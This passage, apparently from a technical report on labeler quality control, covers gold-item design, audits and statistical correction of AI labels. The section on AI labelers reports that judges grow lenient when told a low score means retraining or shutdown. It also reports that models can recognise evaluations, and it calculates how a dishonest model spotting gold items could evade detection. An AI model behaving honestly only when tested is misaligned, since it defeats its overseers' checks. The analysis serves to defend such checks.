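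Errors in estimating each labeler's accuracy don't cancel out when the requester accuses one person. With 21 gold items and dismissal for five or more misses, the requester would wrongly dismiss about 5% of labelers who are 90% accurate and catch only 41% of those who are 80% accurate. The square-root rule also gives no protection against an adversarial labeler who answers gold items honestly and lies on a few chosen subjects, because it assumes that labelers make the same kinds of mistakes on gold items as on other items.

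Giving every labeler 101 gold items instead of 21 would use up 80,000 labels that could have gone to ordinary items, enough to label about 27,000 more items three times each. If the requester kept all the items and accepted fewer labels for each, the squared error would be 16% higher. Wald's test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, clears an honest labeler after about 55 gold items on average. That is a gold share of 11%, and it raises the squared error by only about 5%. It would be sensible to save a few more gold items for later in the job, in case a labeler stops trying after passing.

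No single percentage works for every workload. The table compares the square-root rule with the fixed tests from the previous section, which wrongly fail about 5% of honest labelers and catch about 90% of bad ones.

| Labels per labeler | Density for the best combined answers | Density to catch a random clicker (about 16 gold items) | Density to catch a drop from 90% to 80% (101 gold items) |
|---|---|---|---|
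| 50 | 12% | 32% | impossible |
| 100 | 9% | 16% | impossible |
| 500 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 2% |

Under the square-root rule, a labeler would have to answer more than 10,000 items to get 101 gold items. Someone who labels only 50 items can't be tested for a ten-point drop even if every item is gold. Such people may be common. The referee who asked about questions with a fixed set of answers also objected that *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* assumes equal workloads, when most people in a crowd complete only a few tasks and some complete many. If 10% of every labeler's items were gold, someone with 50 labels would get five gold items and someone with 5,000 would get 500.

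## How large must the gold pool be so that labelers do not recognise it?

If each of the 1,000 labelers answers 20 gold items, the requester needs a pool of about 6,700 to show each gold item no more often than an ordinary one, far more than the 50–100 that Appen recommends. The difference matters little when labelers work alone, because each sees a given gold item only once, but it matters a great deal if they share what they have seen.

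### What recognized gold measures

The requester uses a labeler's gold score to predict their accuracy on ordinary items, which have no answer key. The prediction fails if the labeler can tell which items are gold. If 20 of 500 items are gold, a labeler who recognises them can answer those 20 carefully, click at random on the other 480, and score as well as an honest labeler. An adversarial labeler can answer the gold items honestly and lie on the rest.

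Recognizing only part of the gold also helps. Suppose honest labelers are right 84% of the time. A bad labeler recognizes a share q of the gold items, matches the honest labelers on those, and guesses on the rest. Their gold score falls short of an honest labeler's by

0.34 × (1 − q).

A smaller gap takes more gold items to detect. Catching an ordinary guesser takes 13, but catching one who recognizes half of the gold takes about 50, and one who recognizes 80% takes 280. If the guesser recognizes all of it, no number is enough. Drawing more gold items per labeler from the same pool can make guessers harder to catch, because labelers then see each item more often.

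*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) found that colluding workers can tell gold items from ordinary ones when the gold pool is small, even if a program generates the gold items. However, the workers in the paper's experiments did not neglect the ordinary items.

### Matching the exposure of ordinary items

If N labelers each answer g gold items, they give Ng gold answers in total. When the requester spreads these evenly over a pool of G items, the exposure of each gold item is

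Ng / G.

The exposure of an ordinary item is r, the number of labels the requester buys for it. The two are equal when

G = Ng / r.

If 1,000 labelers each answer 20 gold items from a pool of 300, each gold item appears about 67 times, compared with three times for an ordinary item. For gold items to appear only three times each, the requester needs about 6,667 of them (20,000 answers / 3). If each labeler answers 100 gold items, roughly the number needed to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%, the pool has to grow to about 33,333.

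These pools make up 4% and 20% of the distinct items in the job, the same as the gold density (gold's share of the answers) in each case. The two shares are always equal at equal exposure. Doubling the number of labelers therefore doubles the pool required, even though the number of gold items needed to judge each labeler stays the same.

If three experts must agree on every gold answer, each usable item requires about five expert labels, as calculated earlier. A pool of 6,667 items therefore requires about 33,000 labels, and a pool of 33,333 requires about 167,000. With that many labels, the experts could have labeled every item in the job once.

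Requesters usually use much smaller pools. Appen's *Quality Management*, a lesson for new requesters, describes pages of 5–10 items with one hidden gold item on each. With ten items to a page, someone who labels 500 items would answer 50 gold ones. If 1,000 people did this with a pool of 100, each gold item would be shown 500 times.

*How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) uses 250,000 answers that 3,000 workers on Microsoft's in-house crowdsourcing platform gave to 2,700 training or quality-control items, an average of 93 answers per item. The paper left out items with fewer than 50 answers, so the average for all of Microsoft's gold items was probably lower. At three answers per item, collecting the same 250,000 answers would have required about 83,000 items.

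Each leak also exposes a larger share of a small pool. Suppose that one time in a thousand, a labeler who sees an item posts it where the others can read it. Over 20,000 gold answers, about 20 gold items will leak. That is 0.3% of a pool of 6,667, but more than 6% of a pool of 300.

Showing 300 ordinary items as often as the 300 gold items would not remove the need for a larger gold pool. A labeler could take care over every frequently shown item, which would mean doing 40 items properly instead of 20, and still cheat on the other 460.

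A labeler working alone can't observe any of this, because they don't know what other people have seen. A requester worried only about careless individuals can therefore manage with a few hundred gold items, provided nobody gets the same one twice.

### Matching everything else

Gold and ordinary items need equal exposure when labelers collude, because any difference is a clue to which items are gold. Equal exposure isn't sufficient, because even a labeler working alone may notice that gold items are worded differently, are easier, or have a different mix of answers.

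Liu and colleagues recommend gold items whose correct answers are certain but which otherwise share the format and distribution of the ordinary work. To find them, they run a reward model over the ordinary pairs and select those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50/50. Experts can then remove bad candidates. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident.

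They compared this realistic gold with plain instructions in a study of 90 people. Labelers who got every check right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one, and the difference was larger with the realistic gold.

Using only gold pairs with certain answers still leaves adversaries free to lie on close ones. If 39% of ordinary pairs are close, as in MultiPref, gold would make up about 6% of the clear pairs and none of the close ones. The reward model could also be confidently wrong. If it has learned from bad labels that longer responses are better, it will select pairs in which the longer response wins, and the experts will have to notice the pattern.

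The mix of answers is harder to get right for safety labels. Suppose 5% of ordinary prompts are harmful, but the requester makes half of the 20 gold items harmful so that nobody can pass by marking everything safe. If each labeler then sees 34 harmful prompts, ten of them gold, a prompt that looks harmful has a 29% chance of being gold, compared with 2% for one that looks safe. The requester can narrow this difference by including a larger share of harmful prompts in the ordinary work, if enough are available. Making only one of the 20 gold items harmful would also match the ordinary mix, but would barely test whether labelers notice harm.

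In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to compare original videos with compressed copies on a scale from −3 to +3. One level of compression should have been invisible, so its score should have been near zero. The average was −1.60 without any gold and −1.92 with the original gold items, so rejecting workers who failed them had not helped. Some workers had been relying on an incidental clue that gave the right answer on the gold items but misled them on ordinary ones. After Naderi and Cutler redesigned the gold to remove the clue, 38.8% of submissions failed, and the average score from the rest was −0.09.

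Each session also contained a second set of gold items, which was not used to reject anyone. In the submissions that had passed the first set, 97.5% of the answers to these items were correct.

To find out whether a pool has leaked, a requester could write all the gold together, hold some back at random, and later compare scores on the old and fresh items. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labelers recognize all the old gold and guess on everything else. If each labeler answers two fresh items, the crowd would average 84% on the old gold and about 80.6% on the fresh gold. With 2,000 fresh answers, a gap that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The test needs only 667 fresh items if each is shown to three labelers, but it doesn't identify the 100 who recognize the old gold.

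### Cheaper ways to fill the pool

Microsoft's researchers call gold written by hired experts "expensive, time consuming and error prone". A program can instead generate new items from ones with known answers, an approach Oleson and colleagues introduced in *Programmatic Gold* (2011). The flour question could yield thousands of versions with different ingredients and quantities. For preference labels, the program could plant an error in a correct response and use the original as the gold answer. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Oleson and colleagues' results suggest that requesters can raise gold density this way without spending more.

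The weakness is that the versions resemble one another. Making about 22 versions of each of 300 items would give the 6,667 items needed, but labelers would still see a version of each original 67 times, so anyone who learned to recognize the recipe question would recognize all of its versions. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than models' natural errors.

The requester can instead let the crowd produce the gold. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013), a position paper from Microsoft, proposed automating this and sending the work to better workers as the system identified them. The 2014 paper gives a detailed method, in which the system collects answers to an item one at a time until one answer has a large enough lead to become the gold answer. In the simplest version, the lead after t answers has to reach C√t, where C controls how cautious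 the system is. If C is 2, four matching answers in a row are enough, but after 16 answers the split has to be at least 12 to 4.

The system chooses who answers next by scoring each worker on the share of their past answers that matched the final gold answer, plus a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of all their past answers. Someone with 90 matches out of 100 scores 1.0, while a newcomer with three out of four scores 1.25 and gets the next item. The bonus shrinks as a worker answers more items, so the system increasingly relies on the best workers. In simulations with 1,000 workers, this method needed 35–50% fewer answers per gold item than choosing workers at random to reach the same error rate. The simulations assumed that workers make mistakes independently and that all items are equally hard.

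Promotion can be even cheaper in the running example because every ordinary item already has three labels. If labelers are as accurate and independent as the three experts in the earlier calculation, about 60% of the 160,000 ordinary items will have unanimous answers, nearly all of them right. The requester would have about 95,000 candidates without paying an expert, and could use 20,000 of them once each. Those items would then have an exposure of four, compared with three for other items. Appen similarly lets requesters create gold from items in a previous job on which workers' answers gave high confidence.

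But promoted gold reproduces whatever mistakes labelers share. Abraham and colleagues warn of "self-fulfilling loops", in which workers with good scores agree on a wrong answer, the system adopts it as gold, and their scores rise further. Adversaries could create such loops deliberately. If 100 of the 1,000 labelers always gave the wrong answer, about 3.3% of the unanimous answers would be wrong instead of 0.7%. The effect is much worse if the adversaries concentrate on one subject. If five of the ten Icelandic readers in the earlier example always gave the wrong answer, about three quarters of the unanimous answers on Icelandic items would be wrong. The requester would then dismiss honest labelers for disagreeing with the adversaries.

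*CrowdEval* (Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues, 2018) shows a similar failure in answers from Mechanical Turk. The workers answered 25 rounds of 20 two-choice questions, and about half of them became malicious after round 13. The accuracy of the majority answer fell sharply, so comparing workers with the majority no longer gave a reliable estimate of how many were malicious.

Experts should therefore check some of the promoted gold before the requester uses it. If 3.3% of the answers are wrong, about 90 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The requester also needs a few checks in each language or specialty, because 90 checks across the whole job might miss a rare language such as Icelandic.

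The requester can also retire each gold item after a fixed number of showings, but this doesn't reduce the number of items needed for the same exposure per item. Retiring each item after 20 showings uses up 1,000 items over the job, and retiring it after three uses up 6,667. Retirement does take leaked items out of use soon, and it lets the requester spread the work of writing new ones over the whole job. Retired items can go into the training data with their trusted labels.

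### Checking answers afterwards

In a post-hoc audit, labelers can't recognize the checked items, because the auditor chooses them only after the labels are in. These items come from the ordinary work, so they match it in wording, difficulty and mix of answers. Even AI labelers, which can sometimes recognize tests from their content, can't pick them out.

An audit needs the same number of trusted labels as a gold pool in which three labelers answer each item. Each audited item already has labels from three labelers, so one expert label checks three answers. To check 20 answers from each of 1,000 labelers, experts have to relabel 20,000 / 3, or about 6,667 items. The audit costs less overall because it takes no extra labeler time. Instead of giving 20,000 answers on gold items, the labelers can label about 6,667 more ordinary items three times each.

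If the requester audits a random 4% of items, most labelers will have between 11 and 29 answers checked. A second sample from the work of labelers with too few checked answers will make the numbers more even.

The requester can also concentrate later checks on labelers who did badly in the first round. Suppose 60 labelers look doubtful after about 20 checks each. Relabeling 80 more items from each of them takes at most 4,800 trusted labels, whereas checking 100 answers from every labeler would take 33,333. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites earlier work on choosing the answers from which the requester would learn most about the workers and the correct labels. Some checks should remain random, because if experts looked only at items on which labelers disagreed, they would never check three colluders who gave the same false answer.

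Experts should relabel each item without seeing the labelers' answers. Wu's participants usually failed to notice when shown a choice they hadn't made, and an expert who only has to confirm an existing label might accept a wrong one just as easily.

Audits have two main disadvantages. The first is delay, since the requester has already bought the labels by the time a bad labeler fails the audit. Holding each batch back from training until the experts have finished prevents bad labels from damaging the model, but the requester has still paid for them. The second disadvantage is that random items often have no clear right answer. If the requester counts only items on which three experts agree, the audit takes about five expert labels per usable item, the same as carefully made gold, and leaves the close pairs unchecked.

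The table compares the options for 20 checks per labeler, with one expert label per trusted answer.

| Method | Trusted labels | Labeler answers used for testing | Exposure of each test item | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool, reused | 300 | 20,000 | 67 | Colluding labelers can recognize it |
| Pool with equal exposure | 6,667 | 20,000 | 3 | Expensive, and the content must match too |
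| Gold generated from 300 known items | 300 | 20,000 | 3 per version, 67 per original | Versions resemble one another |
| Gold promoted from unanimous items | About 90 for checks, plus some for each specialty | 20,000 | 4 | Repeats mistakes and lies that labelers share |
| Gold retired after 20 showings | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 | Colluders can still share items before they retire |
| Post-hoc audit | 6,667 | None | 3 | Finds bad labelers only after they have done the work |

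### Telling labelers which items are gold

Some requesters use visible gold, which means they deliberately tell a labeler that an item was a test and show the right answer once the labeler has responded. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this at Amazon with workers who drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs. After each gold photograph, the workers saw the correct boxes beside their own and how many faces they had missed. The researchers scored accuracy from 0 to 100 by how closely the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones, counting a missed face as 0.

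Average accuracy was 73.7 without visible gold and 75.5 with one gold photograph for every four others. Paying by the number of faces, offering bonuses after the task and splitting photographs into smaller jobs did not beat 73.7. An improved version of visible gold reached 79.3, about 7% higher than with none. It tested people often at first and less often later, displayed their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked anyone who failed three gold photographs in a row and had a low enough average. Some of the gain may come from the blocking, and some from differences between workers, since each version had a separate group. But visible gold also seems to help people sustain their effort, because quality held steady with regular feedback throughout the job and declined when all the feedback came at the start.

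Visible gold works by teaching people who want to do the job well. The Amazon researchers recruited from a pool that already excluded intentional spammers, yet a handful of workers still ignored the feedback in the first round of experiments. The researchers also acknowledge that workers can easily flag visible gold for others. A saboteur who sees the correct answer learns which item was a test and what the requester wanted, without becoming any more honest. The item then no longer works as a test for anyone they are in contact with.

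The requester can use both visible and secret gold items, as long as no item is in both pools. Appen's setting for secret test questions hides the answer so that labelers don't find out they have been tested. New labelers could practice on a few dozen visible items, and the requester could then use secret gold or an audit to check whether the training worked.

Feedback also teaches labelers the requester's taste. If the gold answers shown to labelers always favor thorough responses, labelers who prefer short ones will learn to choose the longer response, and expert auditors who share the requester's taste will count the change as an improvement.

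## Do gold items work on AI labelers?

Suppose the requester replaces its 1,000 people with 1,000 copies of one AI model. The copies have the same weaknesses, so all 500,000 labels effectively come from one labeler, and the requester has to estimate one accuracy instead of 1,000.

### Half a million labels from one labeler

Gold items can detect rarer errors in a model than in a person because the model labels far more items. Catching a labeler who reverses 2% of their answers takes 3,200 gold items, which is far more than one person labels but only 0.6% of the model's work. The requester could also test the model separately on each topic. Putting 101 gold items into each of 50 topics takes 5,050 items, about 1% of the labels, and would usually reveal a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% on any one topic. Two or three topics would fail by chance even if accuracy had not dropped, and the requester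 could retest those with fresh gold items.

AI answers are cheap, so trusted labels now account for nearly all of the cost. At five expert labels per usable gold item, the 5,050 items take about 25,000 expert labels. Showing the same items to more copies of a model doesn't help. If 1,000 copies each answer 25 gold items from a pool of 300, the requester gets 25,000 answers but only 300 items' worth of evidence about accuracy. For a model that is right 84% of the time, the true margin of error is about four percentage points, but a requester who treated the 25,000 answers as independent would report half a point.

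Changing the prompt can make the same model label items differently. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. In an identical rerun, the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. When the labeling prompt asked for the verdict without any reasoning and omitted several other instructions, the share of verdicts that changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than reruns alone would explain.

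A single sentence can make an AI labeler more lenient. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three AI models that the model they were judging would be retrained or shut down if it scored low. The judges then gave more lenient verdicts on the same responses. In the worst case, detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. Reading the judges' written reasoning was not enough to reveal the effect.

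The requester should therefore run the gold items through exactly the same prompt and software as the ordinary work. They should rerun them whenever the model's maker updates the model or anyone edits the prompt, because a pass on an earlier version is weak evidence about the current one.

### What a second model adds

Buying the three labels per item from three different companies' models helps less than it seems to, because the models tend to be wrong about the same things.

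*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

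The pattern also appears in specialist work. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such overlaps into a number of independent votes. If k labelers vote and φ is the average correlation between two labelers' errors (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), the votes are worth about

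k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 preference pairs with known right answers, and φ was 0.44. The nine votes were therefore worth about two. By the same formula, three votes are worth 1.6, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.3.

A majority vote of the nine models got 92.7% of the pairs right, while the best model alone got 95.5%. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, as a requester might do with people, did not change the 92.7%. Gold items are probably better used to find the best model than to measure weights for a vote. With the error rates used earlier, it takes about 700 gold items to tell a model with 95.5% accuracy from one with 92.7%, if both answer the same items and their errors have a correlation of 0.44.

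Unanimous verdicts from models are also weaker evidence than they would be if the models erred independently. On a set of language-reasoning questions, judged against the majority view of 100 people, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli estimated that panels of people are roughly twice as independent as panels of models.

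Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts.

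The reason is that two labelers can also be wrong together by coincidence. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 16%, both are wrong on the same item 7.4% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 6.1% of the time when the correlation is 0.26. Cutting both error rates to 12% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce this more, to 5.2%. A requester choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

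### Gold the model has seen, or can spot

People leak gold items to one another through group chats, and a model can pick them up in training. The risk is obvious with public datasets. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) warn in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that popular collections of human judgements may already be in the training data of the models they tested. A model that has memorized the answers will score well on those items even if it is inaccurate on new ones.

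Private gold is safer, but a requester can still spoil it by putting retired items into the training data. Those items are then no longer a valid test for a model trained on them, or on the outputs of such a model. Requesters can check for this the same way they check for leaks among people, by comparing scores on old and freshly written gold.

A model might also recognize a test it has never seen. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use in 746 records of conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' product lines, the newest model scored highest, so models released since then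 may well do better.

Other papers report similar results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting evaluations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of all six models differed between test prompts and real ones, whether or not the models mentioned being tested.

None of this shows that models cheat on gold items. Li and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests when asked directly, and left open whether models think about being tested unprompted. Their records were also whole conversations and agent sessions, many from well-known benchmarks, which are probably easier to identify than one gold comparison among hundreds of ordinary ones. They do cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to recognizing a test changed models' safety-related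 behavior.

A dishonest model that could spot gold equally well would take many more gold items to catch. Suppose it scores 0.89, its suspicion ratings for gold and ordinary items each follow a bell curve, and it behaves honestly on the 10% of ordinary items that look most like tests. It would then also behave honestly on about two thirds of the gold items. Catching it reversing 2% of its ordinary answers would take about 24,000 gold items instead of 3,200.

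Post-hoc audits avoid the problem, and their delay matters less with AI labelers than with people, because a requester can throw out an AI labeler's whole batch of labels and have a different model relabel the items the next day.

### People who pass their work to an AI

Some workers hired as human labelers may be using AI to answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. In the basic five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of participants from the recruitment site Prolific of using AI, and 83.7% of those from Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and each group had only about 50 people, but the difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance.

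A review of earlier work found that most estimates of AI use fell between 20% and 46%, based on self-reports, AI-text detectors, and copy-and-paste records. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that these methods give conflicting estimates. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had seen AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have failed to notice AI-written answers.

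A gold item can't catch labelers who use a chatbot if the chatbot answers it correctly. If honest labelers are right 84% of the time and the chatbot is right 90%, the labelers using it will have the best gold scores, and a requester who pays bonuses for high gold scores will reward chatbot use. Standard attention checks are no harder for chatbots. When Xu and Malkin gave their comprehension question to three commercial chatbots, all three answered correctly.

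Oddly, only 67.4% of the suspected AI users got that question right, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users pasted in AI text for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice ones. The check would have caught about a third of them, but because of carelessness rather than AI use. Their lower score might also partly reflect the platform, since 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk.

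Watching behavior worked better, and the clearest sign of AI use was copying the survey's text and pasting in a long answer from elsewhere. Speed didn't help identify AI users, because suspected users took longer if anything. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of the answers were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked not to use AI were suspected of using it, but with so few people the drop from 8% could be chance.

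Preference labels are harder to police than written answers, because a labeler can show a chatbot a screenshot of the responses and click the one it picks, without copying or pasting any text. Asking for written reasons on some items gives the requester text to examine.

The requester can also use the models' shared errors to catch labelers who rely on a chatbot. If it finds five gold items that careful people usually get right and a popular chatbot always gets wrong, everyone who relies on that chatbot will miss all five. An honest labeler with a 16% error rate on each would miss four or more only 0.3% of the time. But these items don't catch anyone using a different chatbot, and the chatbot's next update may make them useless.

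Whether secret AI use does harm depends on what the requester wanted. A requester who wanted correct answers about flour may even get better ones, but one who wanted three independent opinions does not get them. If 30% of the 1,000 labelers consult the same chatbot, at least two of the three votes come from it on about 22% of items. That share would be about 2% at Prolific's 8% and 93% at Mechanical Turk's 83.7%. If the requester wanted to know what people prefer, the chatbot's votes are not evidence of that.

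### Correcting AI labels instead of rejecting them

So far the requester has used trusted labels to decide whether to keep a labeler. If an AI labeler's errors are consistent, the requester can instead keep its labels and use the trusted ones to measure the error. This works when the requester needs an average, such as the share of responses that break its safety policy or how often a new model beats the old one.

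The method is called prediction-powered inference. The requester has the AI label everything, has experts label a random sample, and adds the average gap between the two to the AI's average:

estimate = average AI label + average of (trusted label − AI label) on the audited items.

Suppose the AI labels 160,000 responses and marks 12% of them harmful. Experts audit 500 at random. The AI had marked 62 of these harmful and the experts mark 52, so the AI's rate is two percentage points too high and the corrected estimate is 10%. The correction removes the AI's bias whatever its cause, because the audit measures the AI's average error.

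How precise the estimate is depends on the spread of the gaps. If N is the number of responses with only an AI label and n the number of audited ones, the variance is

Var(AI label)/N + Var(trusted label − AI label)/n.

With 160,000 AI labels, the first part is almost zero. The second is small if the AI and the experts usually agree. Suppose that in the audit both labeled 42 responses harmful, while the AI wrongly flagged another 20 and missed 10. The margin of error is then about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 if the requester used only the 500 trusted labels.

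When the AI is poor, this correction can be worse than ignoring it, because the gaps vary more than the trusted labels do. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the AI labels a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = average trusted label + λ × (average AI label on everything − average AI label on the audited items).

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the AI's labels. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.65 in the example. That value changes the estimate to 10.1%, with a margin of 1.9 points.

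With the best λ and plentiful AI labels, the requester needs 1 − ρ² times as many trusted labels as without the AI, where ρ is the correlation between AI and trusted labels. In the example ρ is about 0.7, so the requester needs about half as many, and the 500 audited items are as useful as 1,000 would be without the AI. The table applies this to a requester who would otherwise need 1,000 trusted labels, in the simplest case, where both answers are equally common and the AI errs equally in both directions.

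| Correlation with trusted labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels needed, original method | Trusted labels needed, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 1,400 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 600 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 200 | 190 |

The number of trusted labels needed falls slowly as the AI's agreement with experts rises. An AI that agreed with experts 73% of the time, as often as OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about summaries, would reduce that number by only about a fifth.

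Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the method assumes the audited items are a random sample, so a requester can't use only the ones where labelers disagreed. The AI also must not have trained on the audited items, or its errors on them will be unusually small. When Song and colleagues deliberately broke this second rule with data on house prices, the margins of error were too narrow. Trying 20 prompts and keeping the one that does best on the audited items is a milder version of the same mistake.

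### The limit on savings

A better AI labeler should save more trusted labels, but the model it evaluates usually improves too. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an AI labeler no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many AI labels the requester collects.

The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, random audits and methods whose estimates are right on average. It mainly requires that the AI labeler agree with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Suppose 95% of a new model's responses are safe, and an AI labeler catches 80% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The labeler agrees with the trusted labels on about 94% of responses, but using it saves only a third of those labels, because harmful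 responses are so rare that the labeler's mistakes outnumber them.

In the earlier example, the responses were safe about 90% of the time and the AI agreed with the experts on 94%, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a better labeler could have saved more than half. Dorner and colleagues also showed that if the AI labeler makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The savings can be larger when judging is easier than doing, as with a proof that is hard to find but easy to check.

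In tests of the theory on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the possible savings in gold items stayed below a factor of two except when top models judged a much weaker one. Letting the AI give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little, but not enough to raise the savings above a factor of two when it judged a stronger model.

An AI labeler can agree with experts most of the time and still not reduce the number of expert labels needed. If 5% of responses are harmful and the AI marks a random 5% as harmful, it will agree with the experts about 90% of the time and have the right average, but its labels contain no information about which responses are harmful. High agreement also doesn't make comparisons between models reliable. With 85% agreement, the AI's average can be up to 15 points too high for one model and 15 too low for another.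 Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction estimated for one model may not hold for another, so the requester needs new audits for each model it compares.

Dorner and colleagues point out that all this applies to human crowds too. If the crowd is less accurate than the model it is judging, its labels can't replace many trusted ones either.

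### A test for replacing people

Calderon and colleagues designed a test of whether an AI could replace human labelers when a requester has no trusted labels, only people it already relies on. The test needs at least three human labelers and usually 50 to 100 items that all of them have labeled.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it checks whether the AI or that person is closer to the other people's answers, and a tie counts as a win for both. The AI beats the person if its share of wins is clearly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for how much cheaper the AI is. The suggested allowance is 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained labelers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people, after an adjustment for making several comparisons. With the strictest allowance, 0.1, the test usually takes 100 to 150 items.

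The allowance makes the test fairly lenient. If an expert does at least as well as the AI on 85% of items, and the AI does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the gap is 0.15 and the AI can still win, given enough items.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, the best from 2024, on ten datasets. Many passed on tasks such as judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference labeling, where the experts agreed only 66% of the time. Current models might do better, but disagreement among the human labelers makes the test hard to pass however good the AI is.

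For a requester worried about sabotage, the test's main weakness is the same as that of randomly chosen gold, which is that it includes few items on any narrow topic. An AI secretly trained to favor one side in an election could pass easily. The test also compares the AI's answers with the people's, so if the people all prefer longer responses, an AI with the same bias scores better for it.

### A correct average can hide thousands of wrong labels

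Training needs individual labels, which correcting the average doesn't change. In the audit of 500 responses, the AI made 30 mistakes: 20 false alarms and 10 misses. At that rate, the full set of 160,000 responses would have 6,400 false alarms and 3,200 misses. The correction accounts for the net excess of 3,200 harmful labels, but it doesn't identify any of the 9,600 wrong labels, and a safety classifier would train on all of them.

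The reruns in *Behind Aggregate Scores* changed the verdict on more than a fifth of prompts but moved the average score by only about one point, because the changes mostly canceled out.

Wrong labels don't cancel out in this way during training if they follow a pattern. A reward model can tolerate a fair number of random errors, as Wu's experiments showed. But an AI labeler that prefers longer responses makes the same error whenever the longer response is worse, and the reward model learns that preference.

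The requester could apply the correction to the training process. Song and colleagues describe a general version that corrects the average training error instead of an average label. But its guarantees are for simple statistical models with a single best solution, and a reward model has millions or billions of parameters. A few hundred audited items aren't enough to correct each parameter, and any pattern missing from the audit stays in the training data.

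Otherwise someone has to find the wrong labels. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. The detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on the kind of data it had trained on, but only 64–66% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

Experts could instead relabel everything the AI marked harmful. That would take 19,200 trusted labels, compared with 500 for a good estimate of the average. It would remove the 6,400 false alarms but would not find the 3,200 harmful responses among the 140,800 the AI marked safe.

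## Can bad labelers be found from disagreement alone?

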